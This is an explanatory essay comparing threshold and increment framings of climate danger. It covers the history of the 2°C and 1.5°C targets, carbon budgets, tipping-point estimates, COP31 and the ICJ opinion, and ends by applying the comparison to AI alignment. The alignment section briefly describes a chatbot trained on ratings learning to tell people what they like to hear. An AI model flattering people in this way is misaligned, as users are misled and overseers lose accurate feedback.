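# Thresholds or increments: how climate messaging describes danger, and whether "success or doom" misleads AI alignment

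## What are threshold and increment framings, and how did 1.5°C become the line?

Governments and scientists usually summarize climate change as the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since the mid-nineteenth century, before industry had warmed the planet much. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold that rise "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Much of the public understood the two numbers as thresholds beyond which disaster would suddenly follow. Now that the world is about to pass 1.5°C, scientists and officials instead emphasize that every fraction of a degree matters. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about how to describe danger. Many of them speak of a future that goes either right or catastrophically wrong, and the climate experience is a reason to ask whether this framing misleads.

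Framing is the choice of which features of a problem to present to an audience. In threshold framing, a speaker describes a danger as a line that the world either holds or crosses, with disaster on the far side. In increment framing, the speaker describes it as a quantity that does more harm with each added unit. Both appeared in coverage of a United Nations report in September 2026. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) uses threshold framing, starting with its headline. In the Associated Press story *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*, Borenstein (2026) quoted the climate scientist Andrew Weaver, who used increment framing when he said that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that "every tenth of a degree we avoid still means less damage".

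A line drawn at a given temperature can be a policy benchmark or a physical threshold. A policy benchmark is a number that negotiators choose to guide action, and it can be a sensible choice without marking any change in nature. A physical threshold is a level at which a natural system changes its behaviour, as ice does at 0°C. Climate scientists call a critical threshold a tipping point if a system such as an ice sheet would reorganise beyond it, often abruptly or irreversibly. *Two degrees* (2014), a history by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, recounts how Richard Betts, a scientist at the UK's Met Office, compared the 2°C target to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed depends on many factors, so the authorities use judgement and experience to set one limit for everybody. A driver can still crash just under the limit and will usually get home safely just over it. A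 benchmark of this kind doesn't show whether a physical threshold lies beyond it.

### From "dangerous" to 2°C

In 1992, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). They committed to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate ...". They did not say what level would be dangerous, and diplomats and scientists spent the next two decades trying to define it.

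One candidate, 2°C, dated from the 1970s, when the Yale economist William Nordhaus remarked in two papers that warming of 2°C or 3°C would take the climate outside anything seen in several hundred thousand years. The remark was tangential to the papers, and it relied on the lack of precedent for such warming, since Nordhaus had not identified a threshold at 2°C. In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed 2°C as a limit, after also considering sea level and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) as measures. The team warned that warming beyond 1°C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses", and that the risks would grow as the temperature rose. So the researchers who first argued for the 2°C limit thought there might be thresholds well below it, and they were already describing danger in increments.

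Scholars have since found the same looseness in the target. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traced it to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) called a cap on average temperature "far from being a given".

Governments gradually made 2°C an official limit. European environment ministers declared in 1996 that warming should not exceed it. The Kyoto Protocol, the first binding treaty to cut emissions, left the figure out a year later, but by 2008 it was symbolic enough that US diplomats reportedly struck it from a draft summit statement of the G8 group of large economies. On the eve of the 2009 Copenhagen conference, 56 newspapers ran a joint editorial saying that the next 14 days would determine humanity's prospects of taming climate change. Copenhagen produced no binding deal, and governments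 formally adopted the 2°C limit a year later in Cancun. According to Carbon Brief, Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defended the target as "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand and communicate". Those are good reasons for choosing a benchmark, but they are not evidence of a physical threshold at 2°C.

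### Paris and the 2018 report

Low-lying island states had pressed for years for a lower figure, and in Paris in 2015 they got 1.5°C into the text as the more ambitious half of the goal. To many, it looked like a gesture at the time. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes it as having been closer to "a rhetorical aspiration" than a working target. Its standing changed with the report on 1.5°C of warming that the IPCC published in October 2018 at the UNFCCC's invitation. Diplomats had picked the number before scientists worked out what the world would be like at that temperature.

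The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) estimated that human activities had caused about 1.0°C of warming (likely range 0.8°C to 1.2°C), and that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The report also compared the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Borenstein credits that comparison with making 1.5°C the generally accepted goal, because the scientists found dramatic impacts at 2°C that they did not find at 1.5°C. Asayama and colleagues observe that campaigners soon lowered the "safe" limit from 2°C to 1.5°C.

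The IPCC compared two levels of warming and found the higher one a good deal worse. We would expect that result whether harm rose steadily with temperature or jumped at a threshold between the two, so it does not show that safety ends at 1.5°C. If the diplomats in Paris had asked about 1.4°C and 1.9°C, the scientists would presumably have found the higher of those worse as well.

### How a temperature became a date

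The public heard the 2018 report mainly as a deadline, "12 years", rather than as a temperature. Asayama and colleagues explain this deadline as the last step in a process that turned danger into a temperature target, then a quantity of carbon, and finally a date.

The middle step rests on the discovery that peak warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. Any chosen temperature limit therefore has a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit before reaching it. This changed the question from how much we may emit each year (a flow) to how much we may emit altogether (a stock). Dividing the remaining budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out, and so a date.

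Suppose, using round, invented numbers, that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds 0.5°C, that warming stands at 1.3°C, and that the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. The remaining 0.2°C before 1.5°C then corresponds to a budget of 400 billion tonnes, or ten years of emissions. If emissions dropped at once to 20 billion tonnes a year, the budget would last twenty years, and if they dropped to zero, it would not run out. If the estimate of warming were slightly too high, and 1,000 billion tonnes added only 0.4°C, the budget would be 500 billion tonnes, which would last twelve and a half years at the original rate. The projected date for reaching 1.5°C therefore assumes that present emissions continue and relies on an uncertain estimate of how much warming each tonne causes.

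Institutes in Canada and Germany nevertheless put clocks on their websites that count down to when the budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C run out. Asayama and colleagues call the thinking behind these clocks "climate deadline-ism", the habit of turning a temperature target into a date and saying that any action after that date comes too late.

The "12 years" figure draws on a shortcut that Leach and colleagues proposed in 2018. Instead of using modelled carbon budgets, it calculates the time left until the target from the warming observed so far and the current rate of warming. Asayama and colleagues identify this method as an important basis for the IPCC's estimate that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018. The range is wide partly because nobody knew exactly how much the world had already warmed. At an assumed 0.2°C per decade, a world that has warmed by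 1.2°C would reach 1.5°C in 15 years, while a world at 0.8°C would take 35.

Headline writers took the earliest year of the IPCC's 22-year range for when warming would reach 1.5°C and presented it as the deadline for preventing disaster. The Guardian's headline was "We Have 12 Years to Limit Climate Change Catastrophe", with the warning attributed to the UN. The early end of the range now looks about right as a temperature forecast, since the UN expects the world to pass 1.5°C within the next few years. But the range was not an estimate of when it would be too late to act.

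### The turn to increments

The IPCC's next full assessment, its sixth, ended in 2023 with a synthesis report, which is condensed in the *Summary for Policymakers* (2023). The phrase that has lasted from it, which Carbon Brief quoted in its guide to the synthesis, is that losses and damages "escalate with every increment" of warming. That wording applies at any level of warming, while "stay below 1.5°C" stops being usable once warming passes that limit.

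The year 2024 was the warmest on record, at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025), and the first calendar year above 1.5°C (Balkan Green Energy News, *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*, 2026). This did not break the Paris limit, which scientists judge against an average over about twenty years because single years vary. On that measure, warming is still about 1.4°C. Using such a long average means that nobody can observe the crossing as it happens. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that two studies had concluded by February 2025 that the Earth was probably already inside the twenty-year period whose average will exceed 1.5°C.

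Officials gave up the line in stages. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5°C at least temporarily, as Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025) reported. On 2 September 2026 it published *Limiting Overshoot*, and by the count of Eos this was the first time that UNEP had called staying below 1.5°C impossible and not just unlikely. Overshoot means passing a temperature target and later returning below it. Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026) gives UNEP's main figures:

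| | Warming above pre-industrial levels | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Now | about 1.4°C | long-term average, not a single year |
| Peak, most optimistic scenario | 1.8°C | governments carry out all their climate plans and meet additional net-zero targets |
| By 2100, current policies | 2.6°C | no policies beyond those now in force |

UNEP still calls 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition", and its director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above". ICLEI's *Overshoot is not an off-ramp*, written for city governments, sets out the four stages UNEP has in mind: the world exceeds 1.5°C, reaches a peak or plateau, cools, and eventually settles at or below 1.5°C.

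Within that path, UNEP describes harm in increments of both temperature and time. IIASA, a research institute whose staff helped write the report, summarises it as finding that risks intensify "with every fraction of a degree" above 1.5°C. The chance of crossing irreversible tipping points also grows with the number of years the world spends at higher temperatures. Joeri Rogelj, who co-wrote the report, told Borenstein that every five years of delay in cutting emissions adds at least a tenth of a degree to the peak.

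New lines tend to appear, though. To cool again after overshooting 1.5°C, the world would have to remove CO2 from the air on a huge scale, and UNEP doubts that even optimistic growth in removal could lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 therefore requires a peak of no more than 1.8°C, according to Eos, and beyond that it "becomes increasingly challenging". The wording is gradual, but 1.8°C could harden into a line as 2°C once did. It is also the peak in UNEP's most optimistic scenario, which leaves no slack. A historian of climate targets, writing in Carbon Brief about research with Nils Markusson, argues that each earlier change of target allowed new hopes of future technology. A plan to overshoot and then return through carbon removal fits that pattern well.

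UNEP's annual emissions report followed on 21 October and described exceeding 1.5°C as now "imminent and unavoidable". According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the lowest remaining path, which peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, would require emissions cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If governments kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

### Overshoot at COP31

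The members of the climate convention meet each year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirty-first, in Antalya, Turkey, closed on 22 November 2026, two days late. Its presidency wanted a "cover decision" to state the main political messages, and the drafts show how far diplomats had adopted the language of increments.

UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft dated 2 a.m. on the last day, would have had governments reaffirm the Paris goal and then, two paragraphs later, express "deep concern" that they expected peak warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years. They would also have recognised that overshoot "and every increment of warming above current levels" would bring more loss and damage, and held a high-level dialogue on the science of overshoot at their next session. Negotiators had sharpened some of this wording at the last minute. The opening part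 of UNFCCC's 19 November draft gave no date for exceeding 1.5°C and used the phrase "every increment" once, where the later text used it twice.

The later draft also credited governments with "significant collective progress", citing a fall in projected warming from more than 4°C before Paris to around 2.6°C now. This counts as progress only in an increment framing, because someone who cares solely about holding warming to 1.5°C would see both figures as failure. The draft's 2.6°C figure assumes full implementation of current national plans, whereas UNEP projects 2.6°C under current policies.

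Governments adopted none of it. The presidency tabled its final text, UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact* (2026), at 12:45 that afternoon, but it failed to win consensus. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' position in the talks. The accounts disagree about who was at fault, but both describe a dispute over what to do, above all about fossil fuels. Governments do not seem to have split over whether to describe warming as a line or as a quantity.

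### AI alignment and the success-or-doom framing

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it directly. They adjust it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, but it can score well for the wrong reasons. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings, for instance, may learn to tell them what they like to hear. Some researchers fear that a mismatch of aims in a system far more capable than any human could lead to humanity losing control over its own future, or to its extinction. The success-or-doom framing treats alignment as having two possible outcomes, a good future or the loss of everything. Like threshold framing in climate, it holds that what matters is which side of a line the world ends up on. Someone who thinks this way will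 value a partial improvement in alignment only so far as it makes the good outcome more likely. Someone who thinks in increments will also consider how good or bad the futures in between would be, and will count a smaller mismatch as a gain in itself.

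## Is there a cliff edge in the climate at 1.5°C or 2°C?

Scientists know of no physical threshold at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C. Most of the harm from warming grows steadily as the temperature rises. Some parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets and coral reefs, probably have thresholds, and several may lie near 1.5°C. But nobody knows precisely where they are, so the risk of crossing one grows with each tenth of a degree.

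### How warming follows emissions

Carbon budgets rely on the nearly straight line between total CO2 emissions and warming. The IPCC's sixth assessment put the slope at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. (The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least two in three.)

The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs most strongly. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land plants take up a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

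The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. One year of emissions therefore adds about 40 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 = 0.018°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.011°C to 0.025°C. At that rate, CO2 alone warms the world by a tenth of a degree every five and a half years, which fits the estimate Rogelj gave Borenstein for five years of delay. The year of emissions that takes the world past 1.5°C will add about as much warming as the year before it.

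Many impacts also rise steadily. The IPCC looked at days so hot that a given place averaged one every ten years in the climate of the late nineteenth century. It estimated that such days occur 4.1 times a decade at 1.5°C of warming and 5.6 times at 2°C, so each tenth of a degree between the two adds about 0.3 extremely hot days per decade. The heaviest daily downpours become about 7% more intense with each degree of warming, or 0.7% with each tenth.

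### Which parts of the climate may have thresholds

A system can have a threshold when a change in it causes more of the same change. Suppose some ice melts, and each round of melting causes another round half as large. The melting eventually stops, at a total of twice the original melt. If each round were 90% as large as the last, the total would be ten times the original. In general, if each round is a fraction *f* of the last, the feedback multiplies the original change by 1/(1 − *f*). Once *f* reaches 1, the total has no limit, and the ice keeps melting even if the world stops warming. If *f* increases as the world warms, the temperature at which it reaches 1 is a physical threshold.

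In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) searched research on past climates, present observations and models for systems with tipping points. They counted a change as a tipping point only if it becomes self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming and has substantial effects.

Most feedbacks fail this test. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, it exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Since 2008, researchers had listed summer sea ice as a tipping element, a part of the climate with a tipping point. But the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and the ice has shrunk in proportion to cumulative emissions. Models project that ice-free Septembers will happen occasionally above 1.5°C, commonly above 2°C and every year at about 3°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore took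 the ice off the list.

They also found no threshold for the gradual thaw of permafrost, the permanently frozen ground of the far north. Their figures imply that this thaw releases roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 for each degree of warming. That is 2 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree, about as much carbon as people now emit in two months.

Sixteen tipping elements remained on the list. Nine of them affect the workings of the whole planet, and the other seven matter mainly to particular regions. The feedbacks differ from one element to another:

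- **Greenland ice sheet:** As the ice melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster.
- **West Antarctic ice sheet:** Much of the ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As the edge retreats down the slope it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster.
- **Atlantic overturning:** This system of currents, known to scientists as the AMOC, carries warm, salty water north. There the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, and this draws more salty water after it. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, which weakens the sinking, so that less salt arrives.
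- **Amazon rainforest:** The trees return about a third of the basin's rainfall to the air, where it can fall again. Losing some of the forest dries out the rest.

Here are the estimates for these and some of the other elements:

| Tipping element | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Years for the change to unfold (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | about 10 |
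| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.3°C | 200 (100–300) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 (5–50) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 (15–300) |

Anyone who believes in a cliff at 1.5°C can cite the first four rows. Two more of the sixteen best estimates, for the Labrador Sea and for winter ice in the Barents Sea, are below 2°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore concluded that six tipping points become "likely" within the Paris range of 1.5°C to just under 2°C.

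But "likely" meant only that warming would have passed their best estimate of the threshold, which they chose by expert judgement. Twelve of the sixteen estimates are whole or half degrees, so rounding probably accounts for some of the cluster at 1.5°C. Three modelling studies put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5°C, 1.6°C and 2.7°C, and a fourth found no threshold for collapse.

Some of the ranges also start well below 1.5°C. At today's 1.4°C of warming, the world has already reached the lower end of seven of the sixteen ranges. Armstrong McKay and colleagues suggested that the climate may have stopped being safe at about 1°C. So the leading scientific case for climate thresholds doesn't show that 1.5°C is the last safe temperature either.

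Crossing one of these thresholds would not usually raise the global temperature much. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that losing the whole Greenland ice sheet would eventually add about 0.13°C, and that a collapse of the Atlantic overturning would cool the world by about 0.5°C on average. Most of the harm would come from other effects, such as metres of sea-level rise or far colder winters in northwestern Europe. Researchers think that, on balance, tipping one element makes the others more likely to tip, and in the worst case the interactions might produce a threshold for the planet as a whole. The table leaves out these interactions because the review estimated each element separately.

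### What the 2025 assessment changed

Some estimates have since come down. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their threshold at 1.4°C of warming. The report's online summary, Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, now puts the central estimate for reefs at 1.2°C, with a range of 1°C to 1.5°C. The reef researchers are more than 99% certain that reefs would tip even if warming stopped at 1.5°C.

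The newer paper puts the Amazon at risk of large-scale decline between 1.5°C and 2°C, far below the 3.5°C in the table. The 3.5°C estimate covered warming alone, while the newer one combines warming with deforestation. The Amazon's threshold therefore depends partly on how much forest people clear, so no single global temperature can describe it. For the Atlantic overturning, the same paper finds a risk of collapse below 2°C and does not rule out that the world has already passed the threshold.

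Coral reefs come closest to having a cliff edge at 1.5°C, but even they decline over a range of temperatures. The IPCC projected that 70–90% of reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and nearly all of them at 2°C. At the middle of that range, a fifth of the original reefs would remain at 1.5°C, and each further tenth of a degree would destroy about a fifth of those remaining reefs. An individual coral may well have a sharp limit, since water above a certain temperature makes it expel the algae that feed it. But reefs differ in how much heat they are exposed to and how they respond. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) answers the question of what crossing the threshold means with "We're not saying everything is now lost. It's a process."

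The scientists who study thresholds often describe danger in increments themselves. The University of Exeter researchers wrote in their key messages that "every fraction of a degree and every year over 1.5°C matters". Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022), the press release for the 2022 review, also describes the risks as increasing with each tenth of a degree.

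### The dispute over tipping points

Some climate scientists think "tipping point" is the wrong description for many of these changes. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object to the term on scientific grounds and also doubt that it moves people to act.

They start with the range for the Atlantic overturning, 1.4°C to 8.0°C, which is too wide to help set a target. The range has grown with further research, from an equivalent estimate of 3.5°C to 5.5°C in 2008. Differences between models explain some of the spread. In one model the currents collapsed in three runs at 1.4–1.9°C, in another they collapsed in two runs at 2.2–2.5°C, and in most others they only weakened gradually. The models without a collapse offer little reassurance, because the IPCC judged that models tend to make the currents unrealistically stable,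 and they also leave out the water from Greenland's rapid melting.

Kopp and colleagues then question whether a threshold temperature exists. If it did, they argue, two runs of a model with identical emissions should behave the same way. But in at least some models, chance variations in the simulated weather and ocean cause the overturning to collapse in one such run and survive in another.

This is a good argument against a single critical temperature, but it doesn't rule out a self-perpetuating collapse, which does occur in some of the runs. It suggests that collapse becomes increasingly probable over a range of temperatures. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on sudden change in fields from physics to sociology, points out that a threshold can be clear in a model but "blurred by stochasticity", or random variation, in a real system.

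Kopp and colleagues' objection about ice concerns speed. They accept that the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but point out that it is not abrupt on any human timescale. People can adapt much more easily to several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries than to the same rise over one or two. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had already allowed for slow change. Their definition requires a change to sustain itself but sets no minimum speed, and their best estimates of the timescales for both Greenland and West Antarctica were thousands of years. The two groups agree about how ice sheets behave but disagree about whether one term should cover both a reef that dies in a decade and an ice sheet that melts over ten thousand years.

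Kopp and colleagues also criticise the title of the 2022 review for suggesting that 1.5°C is special, when the review found nothing physically distinctive about that temperature. They write that great effort to hold warming at 1.49°C might be justified if scientists knew that several systems would collapse at precisely 1.50°C, but nobody has such knowledge.

Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who co-wrote the 2022 review and led the 2025 report, responded through the climate magazine Grist. He said the critics had misrepresented his group's efforts to clarify the term. His main objection was that readers might conclude that tipping points don't exist, when they "are real and are well established". In June 2025 he and three colleagues followed with a two-page piece, *Advancing science, policy and action in tipping points research*, in the journal that had published the critique.

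Lenton is right that a careless reader might draw that conclusion, but Kopp and colleagues don't. They call many of the phenomena "systemically important and well worth studying", and want scientists to call them "potential surprises" and to specify whether each one is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

They also advised against using tipping points as a single framework for very different systems. Lenton's side has not taken that advice. He co-wrote *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which covers climate, ecosystems and societies together. Börner (2026), who calls tipping points "a buzzword in Earth sciences", would keep the term but define tipping as a persistent nonlinear transition in a system under outside pressure. None of these researchers claims that a known threshold lies at 1.5°C or 2°C.

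### Why an unknown threshold makes the risk gradual

Even a real and sudden threshold produces a gradual risk if nobody knows where it is. Let *D(T)* be the gradual damage at a warming of *T* degrees, *L* the extra loss from crossing the threshold, and *F(T)* the chance that the threshold lies at or below *T*. Then:

expected loss = *D(T)* + *L* × *F(T)*

The whole loss *L* occurs once the threshold is crossed, but the formula multiplies *L* by the probability of crossing it, and that probability rises slowly with warming when the threshold could be at almost any temperature.

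Suppose that crossing the threshold causes a loss of 100, in any unit, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1°C to 3°C. That range contains twenty tenths of a degree, so each has a 5% chance of containing the threshold. Each tenth of a degree of warming therefore adds 5 to the expected loss, on top of any gradual damage, and the step from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds as much as the step from 1.4°C to 1.5°C.

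Now suppose scientists knew that the threshold was exactly 1.5°C. The step that reached 1.5°C would then add the whole loss of 100, and every other step would add only the gradual damage. Threshold framing describes this situation, which would justify an enormous effort to stay just below 1.5°C and much less effort once it was passed.

Suppose warming passes 1.5°C and scientists establish that the system has not tipped. The threshold must then lie between 1.5°C and 3°C, a range of fifteen tenths, so each further tenth adds 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, to the expected loss. If the system is still intact at 2°C, each further tenth adds 10. Passing 1.5°C safely is good news, since the expected loss from stopping at 1.6°C falls from 30 to 6.7. But it also makes the next tenth of a degree more dangerous than it seemed before, because fewer places remain where the threshold could be. It therefore doesn't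 show that the warnings were exaggerated or that a little more warming would be harmless.

The slope is gentle only because the threshold's location is very uncertain. If new evidence put half of the probability between 1.4°C and 1.6°C, each of those two tenths of a degree would add 25 to the expected damage, so better knowledge could make the slope almost a cliff again.

The estimates of Armstrong McKay and colleagues are nowhere near that precise. Suppose each threshold is equally likely to be above or below its best estimate, with the probability spread evenly from there to each end of its published range. Leaving out winter ice in the Barents Sea for now, warming from 1.4°C to 1.5°C would then cross 0.48 of a threshold on average, compared with 0.46 from 1.5°C to 1.6°C and 0.41 from 2.0°C to 2.1°C.

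The Barents Sea is the exception because its range is only 1.5°C to 1.7°C. It would add half a threshold to each of the two tenths of a degree in that range, but the range comes from two models, and the researchers had low confidence in it. This calculation counts a regional loss of sea ice as equal to the loss of an ice sheet, and it ignores how elements affect one another. Still, the other fifteen estimates together give a nearly constant risk per tenth of a degree from 1.4°C to 2.1°C, with no jump at 1.5°C or 2°C.

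### Thresholds that the world may cross unnoticed

The figure of 6.7 rests on the assumption that scientists could tell whether a system had tipped, but with slow systems they often can't. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing". Armstrong McKay and colleagues could not rule out that Greenland and West Antarctica had already passed their tipping points at only 1.1°C of warming. The Thwaites glacier in West Antarctica was retreating by about a kilometre a year towards a ridge some 30 kilometres away, and its eventual collapse may already have been inevitable.

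For a system like this, passing 1.5°C without incident is hardly evidence of safety. In the example above, the chance that the threshold lies below 1.5°C would remain about 25%, and each further tenth of a degree would still add about 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it.

Even for coral reefs, which respond to warming within about a decade, researchers took time to determine whether the threshold had been crossed. The world had already passed 1.2°C, the central estimate of that threshold, when the first Global Tipping Points report came out in 2023, but the reef researchers did not announce a crossing until October 2025. By then a bleaching event had exposed more than 80% of the world's warm-water reefs to dangerous heat, and it had become clear that warming would soon reach 1.5°C, the top of the threshold's estimated range. McField and colleagues add that the oceans warm with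 a delay, so reefs have not yet experienced the full effect of the greenhouse gases already in the air.

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) stress in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* that a system does not automatically tip when the temperature crosses its threshold, because the length of the overshoot also matters. The surface of an ice sheet, for instance, takes time to sink far enough for the melting to sustain itself, so the ice can survive if the world cools before then. Armstrong McKay and colleagues thought that Greenland and West Antarctica might withstand an overshoot of 1.5°C, probably for decades, though exactly how long is uncertain.

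The amount of warming still matters even after an ice sheet is certain to collapse. The further the temperature exceeds the threshold, the faster the sheet loses ice. In the extreme case, Greenland would melt in about 1,000 years instead of 10,000. The sea would rise by the same total, but people on the coast would have a tenth of the time to adapt.

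## What is gained and lost by drawing a line?

Scientists know of no physical threshold at exactly 1.5°C, so the case for drawing a line there has to be political. A line gives governments a common goal and lets everyone else tell when governments have fallen short of it. Critics reply that people take the line too literally, and that this does harm both before and after the world crosses it.

### What a line makes possible

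Throp and Laybourn (2023), in *Global warming*, an essay for the think tank Chatham House, call the 1.5°C target flawed but grant that it gave climate politics "a clearer focus". Asayama and colleagues connect the 12-year deadline with the activism of 2018 and 2019, including the school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They suggest that a deadline might catch on because everybody knows what it is like to run out of time, while degrees and tonnes of carbon convey little urgency to non-experts.

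A line also makes it possible to measure failure. Every year UNEP calculates an "emissions gap" between what governments have pledged and what a temperature goal requires. In 2025, according to Carbon Brief, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. Governments have pledged to cut those emissions by 11–15% by 2035, but the smallest overshoot requires a 45% cut. The gap is 30–34%, or roughly 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year.

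The message that every fraction of a degree matters provides no such figure. A government that cuts its emissions by 5% can truthfully say it has prevented some harm, whether it could have managed 6% or 50%. On this view, it never reaches a point at which it has failed. The drafts at COP31 that credited governments with "significant collective progress" for bringing projected warming down to 2.6°C show how easily governments can take comfort in this.

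The countries that pushed hardest for the 1.5°C limit did so because they might not survive much above it. Campaigners adopted the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". A statement by a group of Pacific students, PISFCC's *The Courts have spoken. Governments,1.5C is a legal redline*, describes the limit as "the line between survival and catastrophe for many communities". *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026) reports UNEP's projection that a sea-level rise of only 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific. UNEP also warned that for small islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

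That warning counts against taking the slogan literally, because the collapse began below 1.5°C. But a small country negotiating with large emitters needs a figure it can get into a treaty and quote back to them later. "As little warming as possible" would be hard to use that way.

### What the International Court of Justice said

The figure has since gained legal weight. In March 2023, after a campaign led by 27 students, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, what international law requires governments to do about climate change. The 15 judges issued a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*.

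The Paris Agreement puts 2°C first and presents 1.5°C as an additional effort. But in Glasgow in 2021, governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in 2023 they repeated this and encouraged one another to align their national targets with it. Under the law of treaties, later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means, so the court held that 1.5°C is now the "agreed primary temperature goal".

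The court treated the 1.5°C goal as addressed to all governments together, so no government is individually responsible for keeping the world below it. But each government must prepare a national climate plan, make every new plan more demanding than the last, and aim for its "highest possible ambition". The judges said that a plan must be "capable of making an adequate contribution" to the temperature goal, rejecting some participants' argument that governments could put whatever they liked into it. A court would judge whether a government had met its duties of conduct by asking whether it had exercised due diligence by using all the means at its disposal.

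A judge can't decide whether a country's contribution is adequate without knowing the temperature goal it is meant to serve. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, concludes that the standard for national efforts is now 1.5°C, not 2°C. The other two requirements could survive without a temperature goal, because a court could still ask whether a plan went further than the previous one or whether the country could have done more. Governments can therefore still fail when progress is judged in increments, but in fewer ways, and failure is harder to prove because a government can always dispute what was possible for it.

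The opinion is not binding, and Down To Earth's *How countries can be held responsible* explains that it takes effect only through national laws, lawsuits and treaties. Cornerstone Barristers' *Bigger than we thought it was going to be* mentions doubts about whether the court was being realistic about the climate. Within four months of the opinion, UNEP acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5°C.

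### Does the target still bind after the world has passed it?

If a target expired once governments had missed it, they could escape their obligations by failing to meet them. Rogelj argued in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate that the Paris commitments "do not disappear once we cross 1.5°C", just as risks don't vanish when someone exceeds a safety limit. He put the odds at seven to one against staying below 1.5°C, even if governments kept all their pledges. But after crossing it, governments would still have to pursue their highest possible ambition, and reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions could reverse some of the excess warming.

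Rogelj and the lawyer Lavanya Rajamani later made the stronger claim in *Science* that crossing 1.5°C increases governments' responsibility to cut emissions and makes adaptation and compensation for climate damage more urgent (summarised in Oxford Faculty of Law's *Lavanya Rajamani co-authors article in ‘Science’ journal*).

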